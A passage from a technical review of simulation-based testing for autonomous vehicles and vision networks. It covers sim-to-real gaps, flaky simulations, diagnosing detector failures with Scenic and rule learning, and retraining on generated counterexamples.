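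Fremont and colleagues had accurate position records for four track runs at GoMentum. They worked out when the dummy actually started, walked and paused in each run, entered those values in the simulator and ran each simulation five times. The table gives average Skorokhod distances between the car's trajectories.

| Track run | Real run to simulations | Between the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
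| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

(No configuration S3 appears elsewhere in the paper, so the label is probably a misprint.)

Gaps of 5 to 11 metres or seconds are too large for the theorem to be useful. In the original simulation of S1, the car stayed 5.45 m from the pedestrian. Subtracting a gap of 5.85 leaves a guaranteed distance of −0.4 m, which does not rule out a collision. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was accurate enough to produce broadly similar runs but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

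The Skorokhod distance reflects the worst moment of a run. A second measure, dynamic time warping, averages over the whole trajectory and gave gaps of only 0.9 to 1.4. Some of the differences arose because Apollo would not start from the real car's exact position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

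Even a perfect simulator would not have reduced the gap to zero, because the real runs varied too. In five track runs of M2, the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Comparing several simulations with several real runs of the same configuration would separate this variation from simulator errors, but would take many more days on the track.

### When the same test gives different results

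The five simulations of each GoMentum run used identical settings, but their results varied. LGSVL itself is deterministic, so Fremont and colleagues traced the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator, where messages can arrive at slightly different times. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other sources of variation for a simulated mobile robot, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations and changes in how long the neural network takes to run.

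Repeated simulations in CARLA can differ even when the driving software is repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that cars and pedestrians could stray up to 59 cm from their average paths. The variation was acceptably small only if the computer ran at 75 percent of its capacity or less and the simulation ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once to save time can therefore change the results.

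In closed-loop tests, small differences can grow into different outcomes. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 31.3 percent gave inconsistent results. In one of these scenarios, the test car met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, the test car got through safely, hit the red car, became stuck, or became stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

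The same researchers repeated the experiment with newer versions of CARLA and the driving network. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports inconsistent results in 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6 percent). They counted a scenario as inconsistent if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs, so some of the 96 may have failed in every run. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In 217 scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three observations, which suggests that the main cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario.

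In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were inconsistent. The driving software and the scenarios were different, so this is not a direct comparison. A repeatable simulator can also be unrealistic, since it can produce the same wrong result every time.

Inconsistent results affect every later step of the loop. If a configuration leads to a crash in 30 percent of runs, a single run will miss the problem 70 percent of the time, while ten runs will all miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10). Passing that test once after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the retraining fixed the problem.

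### Comparing simulators with each other

Track tests are expensive, so several groups compare simulators instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running tests in two simulators and prioritizing those with the same outcome in both. This can filter out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. However, the method may also discard real failures that only one simulator can reproduce, and both simulators may share a flaw, such as pedestrians who are too easy to detect.

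*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast simulators with detailed ones. The fast simulators use simple equations of motion and give the driving software the exact positions of other road users. The detailed ones model physics more fully, and CARLA also supplied lidar data for one of the two driving systems, Autoware Mini, to interpret. Across 592 scenarios run in both kinds of simulator, the verdicts agreed in 78.5 percent for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for the other system, FrenetiX.

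Those figures overstate how well the simulators agree on failures, because most of the agreement was about safe runs. Only 1.7 percent of all scenarios failed in both simulators. In scenarios where another car cut in front of Autoware Mini, a search using only the fast simulator ran about 600 tests in each of six attempts and found no failure that CARLA confirmed. A search using only CARLA found an average of 129 failures per attempt with about half as many tests.

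SimFusion uses both a fast simulator and a detailed one. It trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will agree. If agreement is likely enough, it runs the test in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing with the detailed simulator alone. It also missed some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20 percent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 percent of the FrenetiX tests failed.

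"Confirmed" here means that the failure also occurred in a more detailed simulator. SimFusion's results show how to find failures in CARLA faster, but Sorokin and colleagues ran no tests on a real vehicle, so how often those failures would occur on a road remains unknown.

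## Finding the cause of a failure

Counterexamples show that a system can fail, but not why. It is slow to work out the causes by hand, as the researchers did for the hazardous runs of Apollo's planning software.

### The error table

Dreossi and colleagues call the table in which VerifAI collects counterexamples an error table. In the study of Boeing's taxiing system, Fremont and colleagues recorded every run in it, including the ones that passed. For the parking scenario, such a table might begin like this (with made-up numbers):

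| Trigger distance (m) | Angle to the kerb | Weather | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 14° | dry | −0.6 |
| 12.5 | −17° | rain | −0.3 |
| 13.9 | 12° | dry | 0.4 |
| 18.4 | −11° | dry | 1.9 |

An engineer needs the passing runs for comparison. If 80 percent of all runs were in dry weather, then finding 80 percent of the failures there is no evidence that dry weather causes them. A guided search also distorts the table, because it runs more tests wherever it has already found low values. The engineer should therefore compare the share of runs that failed in each region, not the number of failures.

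The simplest analysis is to plot the robustness value against each feature. The taxiing study varied only six features, so Fremont and colleagues could find the main problems from plots alone. A plot of one feature can hide a problem that depends on two, so they also drew separate time-of-day curves for different types of cloud. These curves led them to discover that the plane's own shadow was causing the network to make errors.

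Automatic methods become more useful when there are dozens of features, because there are too many plots to inspect. Clustering groups rows that lie close together, which helps separate unrelated faults. For example, if a car fails at dawn and at dusk, the average time of its failures is around noon, when it may drive well. Two clusters, one around dawn and one around dusk, would show when the car actually fails.

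Principal component analysis looks for combinations of features. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian 10 m away at 5 m/s, 20 m away at 10 m/s and 30 m away at 15 m/s. Speed and distance both vary widely, but the pedestrian is always two seconds away. The analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, which here is the line where the distance is twice the speed. It also finds the direction in which they hardly vary, which shows what the failures have in common. The method works only for numerical features, which the engineer must first put on comparable scales, and it finds only straight-line relationships. For features with no natural order, such as the model of a car, VerifAI looks for the values that occur most often among the counterexamples.

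### Which component is at fault

Before studying a network's mistakes, an engineer should check whether they contributed to the failure. To do this, the engineer replaces the network's output with the true values, as a perfect classifier would produce, and runs each counterexample again. If the car or plane now passes, the failure depended on an error in the network's output.

Boeing's network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position and heading, the plane satisfied its specification in every configuration that had previously produced a failure. They concluded that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

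The same test would help explain the simulated crash in which a network failed to detect traffic cones in front of an orange car. If the car still crashed when the controller received the true distance to the cones, starting to change lanes 15 m away from them would be too late even with a perfect network.

If a failure disappears when an engineer replaces the network's estimates with the true values, there may be more than one remedy, since a more cautious controller might have avoided the failure even with the wrong estimates. The substitution can also remove the network's delay along with its errors. To tell which caused the failure, the engineer can supply the true values a tenth of a second late. Planning software is harder to test this way because there is usually no single correct plan to substitute.

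### One car seen as three

Fremont and colleagues investigated one mistake by SqueezeDet, the car detector they had tested in good and bad weather. The image showed one car from behind, at a slight angle, and the network drew three boxes. Its recall was 100 percent because it found the car, but its precision was only 33.3 percent because two of the three boxes were wrong.

They wrote the scene as a Scenic program, then made nine variants that kept most features fixed and let the rest vary. Each variant produced 150 images. If changing a feature made the extra boxes go away, that feature had probably contributed to the mistake.

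| Round | What varied | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| 1 | Background | 50.5% |
| 1 | Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% |
| 2 | Position, but still close to the camera | 53.1% |
| 2 | Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| 2 | Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| 2 | Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| 3 | Position, but still close and at the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
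| 3 | Model, with the car still close | 58.6% |

Recall was at least 98.6 percent throughout, so the extra boxes were the only real problem.

The first round pointed to the car's model and colour, since varying them brought precision close to the 83.1 percent the network had achieved on general images. The background seemed to matter least. In the second round, varying the viewing angle as well as the position raised precision from 58.9 to 67.5 percent, which suggested that the angle mattered too. The third round tested close cars. With the viewing angle fixed, precision was 52.4 percent for these, compared with 58.9 percent for cars at any distance. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed, but that the model made little difference among close cars.

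The conclusion that closeness matters rests on a gap of 6.5 points, about the same size as the 5.5-point gap (53.1 against 58.6 percent) used to conclude that the model matters little for close cars. An image of one car with one, two or three boxes has a precision of 100, 50 or 33 percent, so two sets of 150 images could differ by about six points by chance alone. A larger gap in the table gives better evidence that closeness matters. Precision was 53.1 percent when the position varied but the car stayed close, and 67.5 percent when both position and angle could vary freely, although these two variants may differ in more than distance.

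The background may also matter more than it appeared to in the first round. Varying it raised precision from 33.3 to 50.5 percent for the original car. But when the model and colour were already varying, varying the background too lowered precision from 80.3 to 61.3 percent. The original street was apparently a hard background for the original car and an easy one for many others. Changing one feature at a time cannot reveal this interaction.

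Such comparisons are still better evidence of a cause than a pattern in an error table, because the researchers chose what to change and kept other features fixed. The comparisons show which features of the scene affect the mistake, but not what in the network or its training data causes it. A stronger test of an explanation is whether it leads to a repair, and retraining with images of close cars did reduce the number of false boxes.

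### Learning rules from many images

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated the search for such features. They wrote four Scenic programs for difficult traffic situations and generated 950 images from each for learning rules, plus another 950 for testing them. The detector was again SqueezeDet, trained on a separate set of 10,000 images.

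A program first labels each image as correct or incorrect, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × cars found / (2 × cars found + false boxes + cars missed)

An image counts as correct if its score is above 0.8. If there is one car and the detector finds it but adds one false box, the score is 2/3, so the image is incorrect. If there are four cars and the detector misses one, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the image is correct. An image of a busy scene can therefore be labeled correct even if the detector missed the car that is about to cause a collision.

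A learning algorithm then searches for rules that predict the label from the features of the scene. Kim and colleagues compared two methods. A decision tree splits the images at the feature and value that best separate the detector's correct results from its incorrect ones, then splits each part again. Each path through the tree is a rule. The anchors method starts from one image and searches for a few conditions that make the same outcome very likely in similar cases. This requires trying many variations, so the researchers trained a fast model to predict the detector's result without rendering an image. They also tried grouping the images by patterns of activity inside the network before learning the rules, which improved the rules for success but tended to make the rules for failure worse.

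Finally, the researchers added the best rule to the Scenic program as a requirement, so that it generated only scenes that obeyed the rule.

| Situation | Correct images, before and after adding a success rule | Incorrect images, before and after adding a failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car cutting across a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
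| Three cars merging in low sun | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| Car swerving in while another crosses the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

The detector stayed the same, so the rise from 65.3 to 89.4 percent means that the rule picked out scenes the detector already handled well, those where the other car was more than about 11 m away. The corresponding rule for failures required the other car to be within 8.84 m, to be a model called Pranger, and to be on one side of a line across the map. Both rules fit the earlier finding that SqueezeDet had trouble with close cars.

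A precise failure rule may cover only a small share of the failures. The game offered 14 car models. If each was equally common, the Pranger rule applied to at most one scene in 14 and could account for less than a fifth of the failures in that situation. An engineer who fixed only what the rule described would leave most of those failures in place. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero.

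Rules can also be too specific to act on. For the swerving car, the best failure rule consisted of the models of three cars and ranges for the amounts of red, green or blue in the paint of two of them. The rule raised the failure rate on 500 newly generated images, so it was not just a quirk of the original data, but it is unclear what an engineer should conclude from it.

A rule can use only features in the table. Grand Theft Auto V sometimes added unrequested pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often misclassified them as cars. The game provided no data about these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspected this was why the anchors method did poorly on the scenes with a partly hidden car.

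### Explaining failures in real photographs

Rule learning requires the parameters of every image, which real photographs lack. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) present SEDE, a method that uses a simulator to supply the missing parameters. They tested it on networks that monitor a car's occupants, for example to detect which way the driver's head is turned.

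SEDE begins with the real images that the network got wrong. For each one, it calculates a heatmap of how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the idea that similar activity in the network suggests a similar cause of failure.

For each group, a genetic algorithm searches for simulator settings that produce matching images. It makes small changes to the settings, keeps those that bring the heatmap closer to the group's, and repeats. There are three searches:

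- One finds varied images that belong to the group, whether or not the network gets them wrong.
- Another finds an image near each of these that the network does get wrong.
- The last finds, for each wrong image, a very similar one that the network gets right.

The failing images need to vary because they may otherwise share a feature that has nothing to do with the failure. If a search produced only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, the resulting rule would wrongly include eye colour as a cause. Similar images on which the model is correct help to locate the boundary between success and failure.

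SEDE then learns an ordered list of rules from the simulator settings. In one example from Fahmy and colleagues, slightly simplified, the list reads:

1. If the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34 degrees, the network is correct.
3. Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30, the network fails.
4. Otherwise, if it is tilted 60 degrees or less, the network is correct.
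5. In all other cases, the network fails.

For a head turned 40 degrees, the network should therefore be correct at a tilt of 20 degrees and fail at 65.

The learning algorithm leaves out any feature that the wrong and right images share. If everyone in both sets is looking up, the rules will omit this, even though the failure may happen only when people look up. SEDE therefore adds the range of values that each missing setting takes in the wrong images.

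In the regions that SEDE's rules described, the networks' accuracy dropped by up to 80 percent. The rules also let engineers estimate how often drivers will be in such a position, which they can't do from the failed images alone. But SEDE can express a cause only in terms of the simulator's settings. If glare on glasses causes a failure and the simulator doesn't include glasses, SEDE will either find no matching images or attribute the failure to something else.

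### Varying a failure without losing its cause

Once engineers have an explanation for a failure, they need variants of the failure to check the explanation and to test later versions of the software. The variants must have the same cause as the original failure, since two collisions may have entirely different causes.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to produce such variants for Autoware, an open-source driving system. A model reads the record of a failure and describes its cause in a fixed format: the objects involved, how they interacted, what went wrong, and what must stay the same. In one case, the car failed to avoid another road user in its path. The model then suggests changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should preserve this conflict. Ordinary code turns each suggestion into a scenario file, so the model does not set the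 final coordinates. After the simulation, people compare the video and other records with the original failure.

In a test on 30 failures, six language models wrote 180 variants. For comparison, they wrote another 180 from only a summary of the scenario and a label such as "collision".

| | With a description of the cause | With only a summary and label |
|---|---|---|
| Some violation occurred | 94 | 87 |
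| Same cause, clearly | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Same cause, clearly or partly | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

The difference in clear cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). The difference is more convincing when partial matches are also counted (p = 0.011), but those include runs with incomplete evidence. For an engineer, the more useful result may be that 29 of the 94 violations in the first column were not clear repeats of the original failure, although a test suite that checked only for a violation would have counted all 94.

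For nine of the failures, no model produced a clear match at first. Cao and colleagues then reran one model with the results of the earlier attempts. It produced clear matches for three of the nine within two rounds, and two more rounds added none. The remaining six all involved several kinds of violation at once, and some had contradictory records. A language model's description of the cause is only a hypothesis, so variants that preserve it may still miss the real fault.

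In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose a larger role for language models, which would read the scenario, the simulator settings and the record of the run, then suggest explanations for the failure and write follow-up tests. Their example is a drone that loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, in gusting wind and with poor satellite positioning. The follow-up tests might use stronger gusts, a different path for the person, or an earlier loss of positioning.

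The four-page AutonomyLens paper presents a design but no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the tool's explanations would be correct or its tests useful. The only figure for its benefits, a 50 to 80 percent reduction in effort from automating such work, comes from initial interviews with practitioners. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may give a neat explanation for a failure that had several causes. Making the conditions harsher would not expose this mistake. To separate the effects of wind and poor positioning, an engineer would need to run the mission with both problems, with each alone, and with neither.

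### Looking for the failure in recorded data

An explanation found in simulation may apply only to the simulator. Rebuilding the situation on a test track is slow, but a company with a large archive of labelled driving data may already have recorded it. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) uses a Scenic program to search such an archive.

A recording matches the program if the program could have generated its opening scene and every object in the program then behaves in a way the program allows. Extra cars and pedestrians in the recording do not affect the match. The algorithm uses the labels, which list each object's position, lane and behaviour, and does not use the images.

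In their example, a car follows its lane towards a stationary car and changes lanes when the gap falls below a random threshold between 1 and 15 m. The recording has two cars. The algorithm first tries treating the stationary one as the car that changes lanes, and rejects this because the program does not allow that car to stand still. It then swaps the roles and checks each time step:

| Gap (m) | What the program allows | What the car did |
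|---|---|---|
| 20 | Follow the lane | Followed the lane |
| 14 | Follow the lane or change lanes | Followed the lane |
| 10 | Follow the lane or change lanes | Changed lanes |
| 6 | Follow the lane or change lanes | Changed lanes |
| 1.4 | Follow the lane or change lanes | Followed the lane |

Every action is allowed, so the recording matches. An engineer can run the detector on the real images from those moments to see whether it makes the same mistake. If the archive contains no match, the training data may also lack such situations, which could explain the failure.

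Kim and colleagues tested the search on 20 short videos from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It gave the right answer for 80 percent of them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which watched the videos, did so for 60 percent and 45 percent. Those two models date from 2024 and also had to point out the relevant objects, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The search's errors came from incorrect labels. In one video, the labels showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was only turning left.

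The algorithm may have to try every way of assigning recorded objects to roles in the program. With eight objects there are 40,320 ways, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit. The algorithm also cannot handle behaviours that store a value for later use, so an engineer would have to rewrite the parking scenario, where the other car's behaviour sets a trigger distance once and stores it. It can search only for what the labels record, so it cannot find traffic cones in front of an orange car unless the labels include colour.

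Kim and colleagues tested only the search. They did not check whether a failure from simulation recurred in the matching videos. Such a check could confirm that a detector misses the cones in real images, but not that the car would then crash, because a recording cannot respond to the car's actions.

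## Retraining on generated failures

Fremont and colleagues traced SqueezeDet's extra boxes mainly to cars close to the camera. The obvious remedy is to generate images of close cars and train the network on them. An engineer still has to decide how many to use, what to do with the old images, and whether to retrain from scratch.

### Choices in a retraining step

Adding new images keeps all the old ones but also makes the training set larger, which often improves a network regardless of what the new images show. If a network improves after an engineer adds 250 failures to 5,000 images, adding 250 ordinary images might have helped as much. Replacing 250 of the old images with failures keeps the set the same size, so a consistent change in performance must come from the content of the images.

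The new images can be the counterexamples or images sampled from a broader scenario. VerifAI, by Dreossi and colleagues, can pick images from the error table at random or pick ones that closely resemble each other. It can also generate new images based on a principal component analysis. Sampling from a broader scenario protects better against memorisation, but someone first has to find the cause of the failures.

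Fine-tuning continues from the network's existing weights and often changes only some of its layers. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, which matters for large driving models, but training on the new data can overwrite what the network had learned.

The hard cases also need a weight, meaning their share of the training examples. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, let the failures set part of this weight. They retrained driving networks over five rounds to handle a pedestrian who steps out from behind another vehicle. They sorted the scenarios into four bins by the time left before a collision when the pedestrian appears. After each round, every bin b received a share of the new scenarios in proportion to its failure rate m(b), with a small minimum:

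share(b) = m(b) / (sum of m over all bins)

If the failure rates were 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, the next 400 scenarios would divide into 160, 120, 80 and 40.

### Counterexamples and classical augmentation

Classical augmentation makes extra training images by cropping, flipping or blurring existing ones. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared this with training on counterexamples, which are generated images that the model gets wrong. The image generator pasted one to three cars onto pictures of roads and varied the cars' positions, the brightness and other features. After the object detector SqueezeDet was trained on 1,500 of the generated images, its precision and recall were both about 98 percent on 750 ordinary test images.

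The researchers then searched for images on which precision or recall fell below 75 percent. For each search method, they added 750 of these failures to the training set and kept another 750 for testing. The table shows results on a mixture of the test failures, averaged over five experiments.

| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Classical augmentation of half the images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
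| 750 failures from random search added | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures from a Halton sequence added | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 failures from the cross-entropy method added | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 failures found with the error table added | 76.6% | 88.1% |

All the sets of counterexamples beat classical augmentation on precision, and all but the cross-entropy set beat it on recall. The cross-entropy method tends to find failures that are similar to each other, which may explain its lower recall. For the last row, the researchers limited the search to features common among earlier failures, and a third as many images worked about as well.

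The first row exaggerates the gains because the test used images on which the original network had already failed. A second network, trained on the same 1,500 images from a different random start, would fail on partly different images and so would probably score higher on this test. Comparing the retrained networks with one another avoids this problem. The experiment also lacked a network trained on 750 additional ordinary images, so some of the retrained networks' advantage over the original may come from the larger training set.

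### Replacing part of the training set

Fremont and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed. For their first experiment, they took 5,000 images from a public dataset of screenshots taken at regular intervals as Grand Theft Auto V's computer-controlled driver roamed. They replaced a random 250 of these (5 percent) with images from a short Scenic program that puts one car partly behind another. They trained SqueezeDet eight times on each kind of training set, original and mixed, with a new random selection each time.

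| Training set | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, original test set | Recall, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 original images | 62.8 ± 6.1% | 65.7 ± 4.0% | 72.9 ± 3.7% | 37.1 ± 2.1% |
| 4,750 original, 250 overlapping | 68.9 ± 3.2% | 67.3 ± 2.4% | 73.1 ± 2.3% | 37.0 ± 1.6% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, a difference in precision as large as 6.1 points would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The small gain in recall could easily be due to chance. A single run of each kind would have been weak evidence, because precision varied among networks trained the same way by about as much as the gain in precision.

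The program that generated the training images also generated the overlapping test images, always placing the second car 4 to 10 m beyond the first. The experiment therefore did not test other kinds of overlap, such as a lorry hiding a cyclist.

The second experiment followed the diagnosis of the extra boxes. The researchers replaced 400 images, 10 percent of the training set, and tested the retrained networks on 400 images from the general scenarios.

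| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Classical augmentation had helped in the 2018 experiment, where it altered 750 varied images. Here it produced 400 versions of one picture, and the network got worse. The narrower of the two close-car scenarios helped less than the broader one, perhaps because the network overfitted to the limited range of angles.

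Fremont and colleagues give only one figure for each of these training sets, with no measure of spread. If precision varied between runs as much as in the first experiment, chance could account for much of the 4.5-point gain.

### Testing the repair on real photographs

Fahmy and colleagues used real images to measure the effect of retraining. For each group of failures that SEDE had explained, they generated 50 simulated images that matched its rules. They retrained the network on these images, all its real training images, and 5 percent of its old simulated ones. For comparison, they replaced the SEDE images with the same number of randomly generated images, or of images chosen by HUDD, an earlier method that selects the randomly generated images most similar to each group of failures.

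| Network | Original accuracy | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

Retraining with random images made two of the three networks worse. Fahmy and colleagues think this happened because the simpler simulator rarely produces a hard image by chance, so the new training set contained too many easy ones.

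The accuracies are averages over ten repeats. In each repeat, the researchers trained three networks and kept the one with the best score on the test set, which favours all three methods over the original network. SEDE and HUDD also used failures from that test set, so testing on new photographs would give a fairer estimate of their gains.

### Retraining driving policies

A driving policy, a network that chooses the car's path, needs a different kind of label than an object detector does. A simulator can supply the correct box around a car, but someone has to work out what the policy should have done.

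In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) automated this for two policies, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Their search steers another vehicle towards the policy's planned path. Rendering images at every step would take too long, so the search gives the true positions of all vehicles to a copy of the policy's planning layers. A solver then looks for an escape path to serve as the label. The researchers discarded the 15 percent of attacks for which it found none. They rendered only the final 50 scenes for each policy and repeated each one eight times in the training data, so these scenes made up 13.6 percent of the examples.

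The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test built from recorded streets. The retrained policies' figures are averages over three training runs.

| 50 scenes used for fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at either policy | 19.1% | 38.8% |
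| Attacks found against the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks found against the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each policy improved most on attacks found against itself. Similarly, *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports that a generator tuned on one policy mainly found that policy's failures and did not transfer to others. A company that replaces its driving policy should therefore search for failures again, although old counterexamples may still help somewhat.

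When a planner is retrained on generated scenarios, the choice of labels can matter more than the scenarios themselves. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner on 1,121 motorway scenarios in which another car cut in or braked. The planner then failed in 34.0 percent of critical test scenarios, compared with 36.8 percent after fine-tuning on old data alone. When the researchers changed the labels so that the planner's car kept at least 1.5 seconds behind the other vehicle, failures fell to 26.7 percent. But in harmless versions of the same scenes, the planner's progress fell by 3.7 percent of the distance the recorded driver had covered, compared with 1.1 percent under the first set of labels.

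Luo and colleagues also tested a retrained policy, ReCogDrive, on a full-size vehicle. In simulation, retraining had raised the share of pedestrian scenarios without a predicted collision from 39.0 to 76.5 percent. The real vehicle passed safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five before retraining. With so few attempts, a result at least this favourable would occur about 10 percent of the time even if retraining had no effect. The policy had mainly learned to slow down before reaching the vehicle that hid the pedestrian, and it still braked weakly once the pedestrian appeared.

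### Overfitting to the counterexamples

A network can learn the particular streets and vehicles in its new training data instead of how to handle the situation. Testing it on scenes from places it did not see in training can reveal this. Luo and colleagues split their recorded scenes into 100 for training, 20 for choosing between versions of the network and 20 for the final test.

Testing a retrained system on new routes is only a partial check if the types of encounter stay the same. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on eight routes cut the average collision rate on two other routes from 85.4 to 7.2 percent. But each policy was trained and tested on a single type of scenario. A stricter test would leave one type out of training, such as by training on cut-ins and testing on vehicles that cross from the side. If only the results for cut-ins improve, the network has learned a narrow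 response.

Training for too long can also cause overfitting. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, fine-tuned SparseDrive on 100 generated scenes mixed with 100 real ones. Its closed-loop results were best after two passes through the data and then got worse. The version from the second pass reduced collisions in NeuroNCAP from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. The researchers appear to have chosen this version by its score on that same benchmark, which would make the result somewhat optimistic. (Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0 percent for SparseDrive before any fine-tuning, so the two set-ups must differ and their results are not comparable.)

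*F4R* (2026) rebuilds scenes in which a real robot failed and trains the robot in simulation on variations close to the failure. One example is closing a drawer whose orientation differs from that in the demonstrations, a task the original policy never completed. The paper argues that varying everything widely may dilute the training on relevant failures and increase the sim-to-real gap.

### Learning the renderer's quirks

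If every emergency in the training data is computer-generated and all the ordinary driving is real, a policy can learn to brake whenever an image looks artificial. That policy would still do well on new emergencies from the same renderer. An engineer can catch this by testing the policy on harmless scenes from that renderer, on emergencies from a different renderer, and on real data.

Luo and colleagues made this shortcut harder to learn by pairing every pedestrian scenario with a rendering of the same street and obstructing vehicle without the pedestrian. They also included rendered scenes with nothing added. Seyam and colleagues used a generative video model for training, while NeuroNCAP reconstructs its images from recordings, so the lower collision rates cannot come only from quirks of the training renderer.

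### Losing performance elsewhere

Dreossi and colleagues repeated their 2018 procedure for three rounds. In each round, they searched for failures of the latest network, added some to the training set and kept others for testing. They tried adding four different amounts each time. The table shows the precision of the best network from each round.

| Network | Ordinary images | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
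|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

The three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. They sampled at random, so if each search collected the same number of failures, failures were about four times rarer in the third search than in the first.

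Of the eight networks trained in rounds 2 and 3, six had lower precision on the first set of failures than the best network from round 1, even though the training set still contained the failures added in round 1. Three of the six scored only 71 to 73 percent, close to the original network's score. All eight had a precision of at least 98 percent on ordinary images, so an engineer who tested only on those would have missed the problem. An engineer can catch it by keeping a test set from every round and testing each retrained network on all of them.

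Keeping old examples in the training data reduces forgetting. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for retraining robots, keeps the corrective experience from every earlier round. Luo and colleagues mix in ordinary driving and some scenarios from previous rounds.

Earlier retraining can also make a new skill harder to learn. When Luo and colleagues trained the original ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs, it stopped before the line in 66.7 percent of cases. When they started from the version already trained on pedestrians, it stopped before the line in only 35.8 percent, although it largely kept its skill with pedestrians.

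### Too many emergencies in the training data

Over-representing rare events changes what a network expects. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 1,000, and the camera picks up a vague shape that is ten times as likely to appear when someone is there. On real roads, the chance that the shape is a pedestrian is

10 × 0.001 / (10 × 0.001 + 0.999), or about 1 percent.

In a training set where half the vans hide a pedestrian, the chance is 10/11, or 91 percent. A network that has learned these odds may brake for almost every vague shape. Some extra caution is sensible because a collision is far worse than a needless stop, but engineers should choose how much rather than leave it to the training mix.

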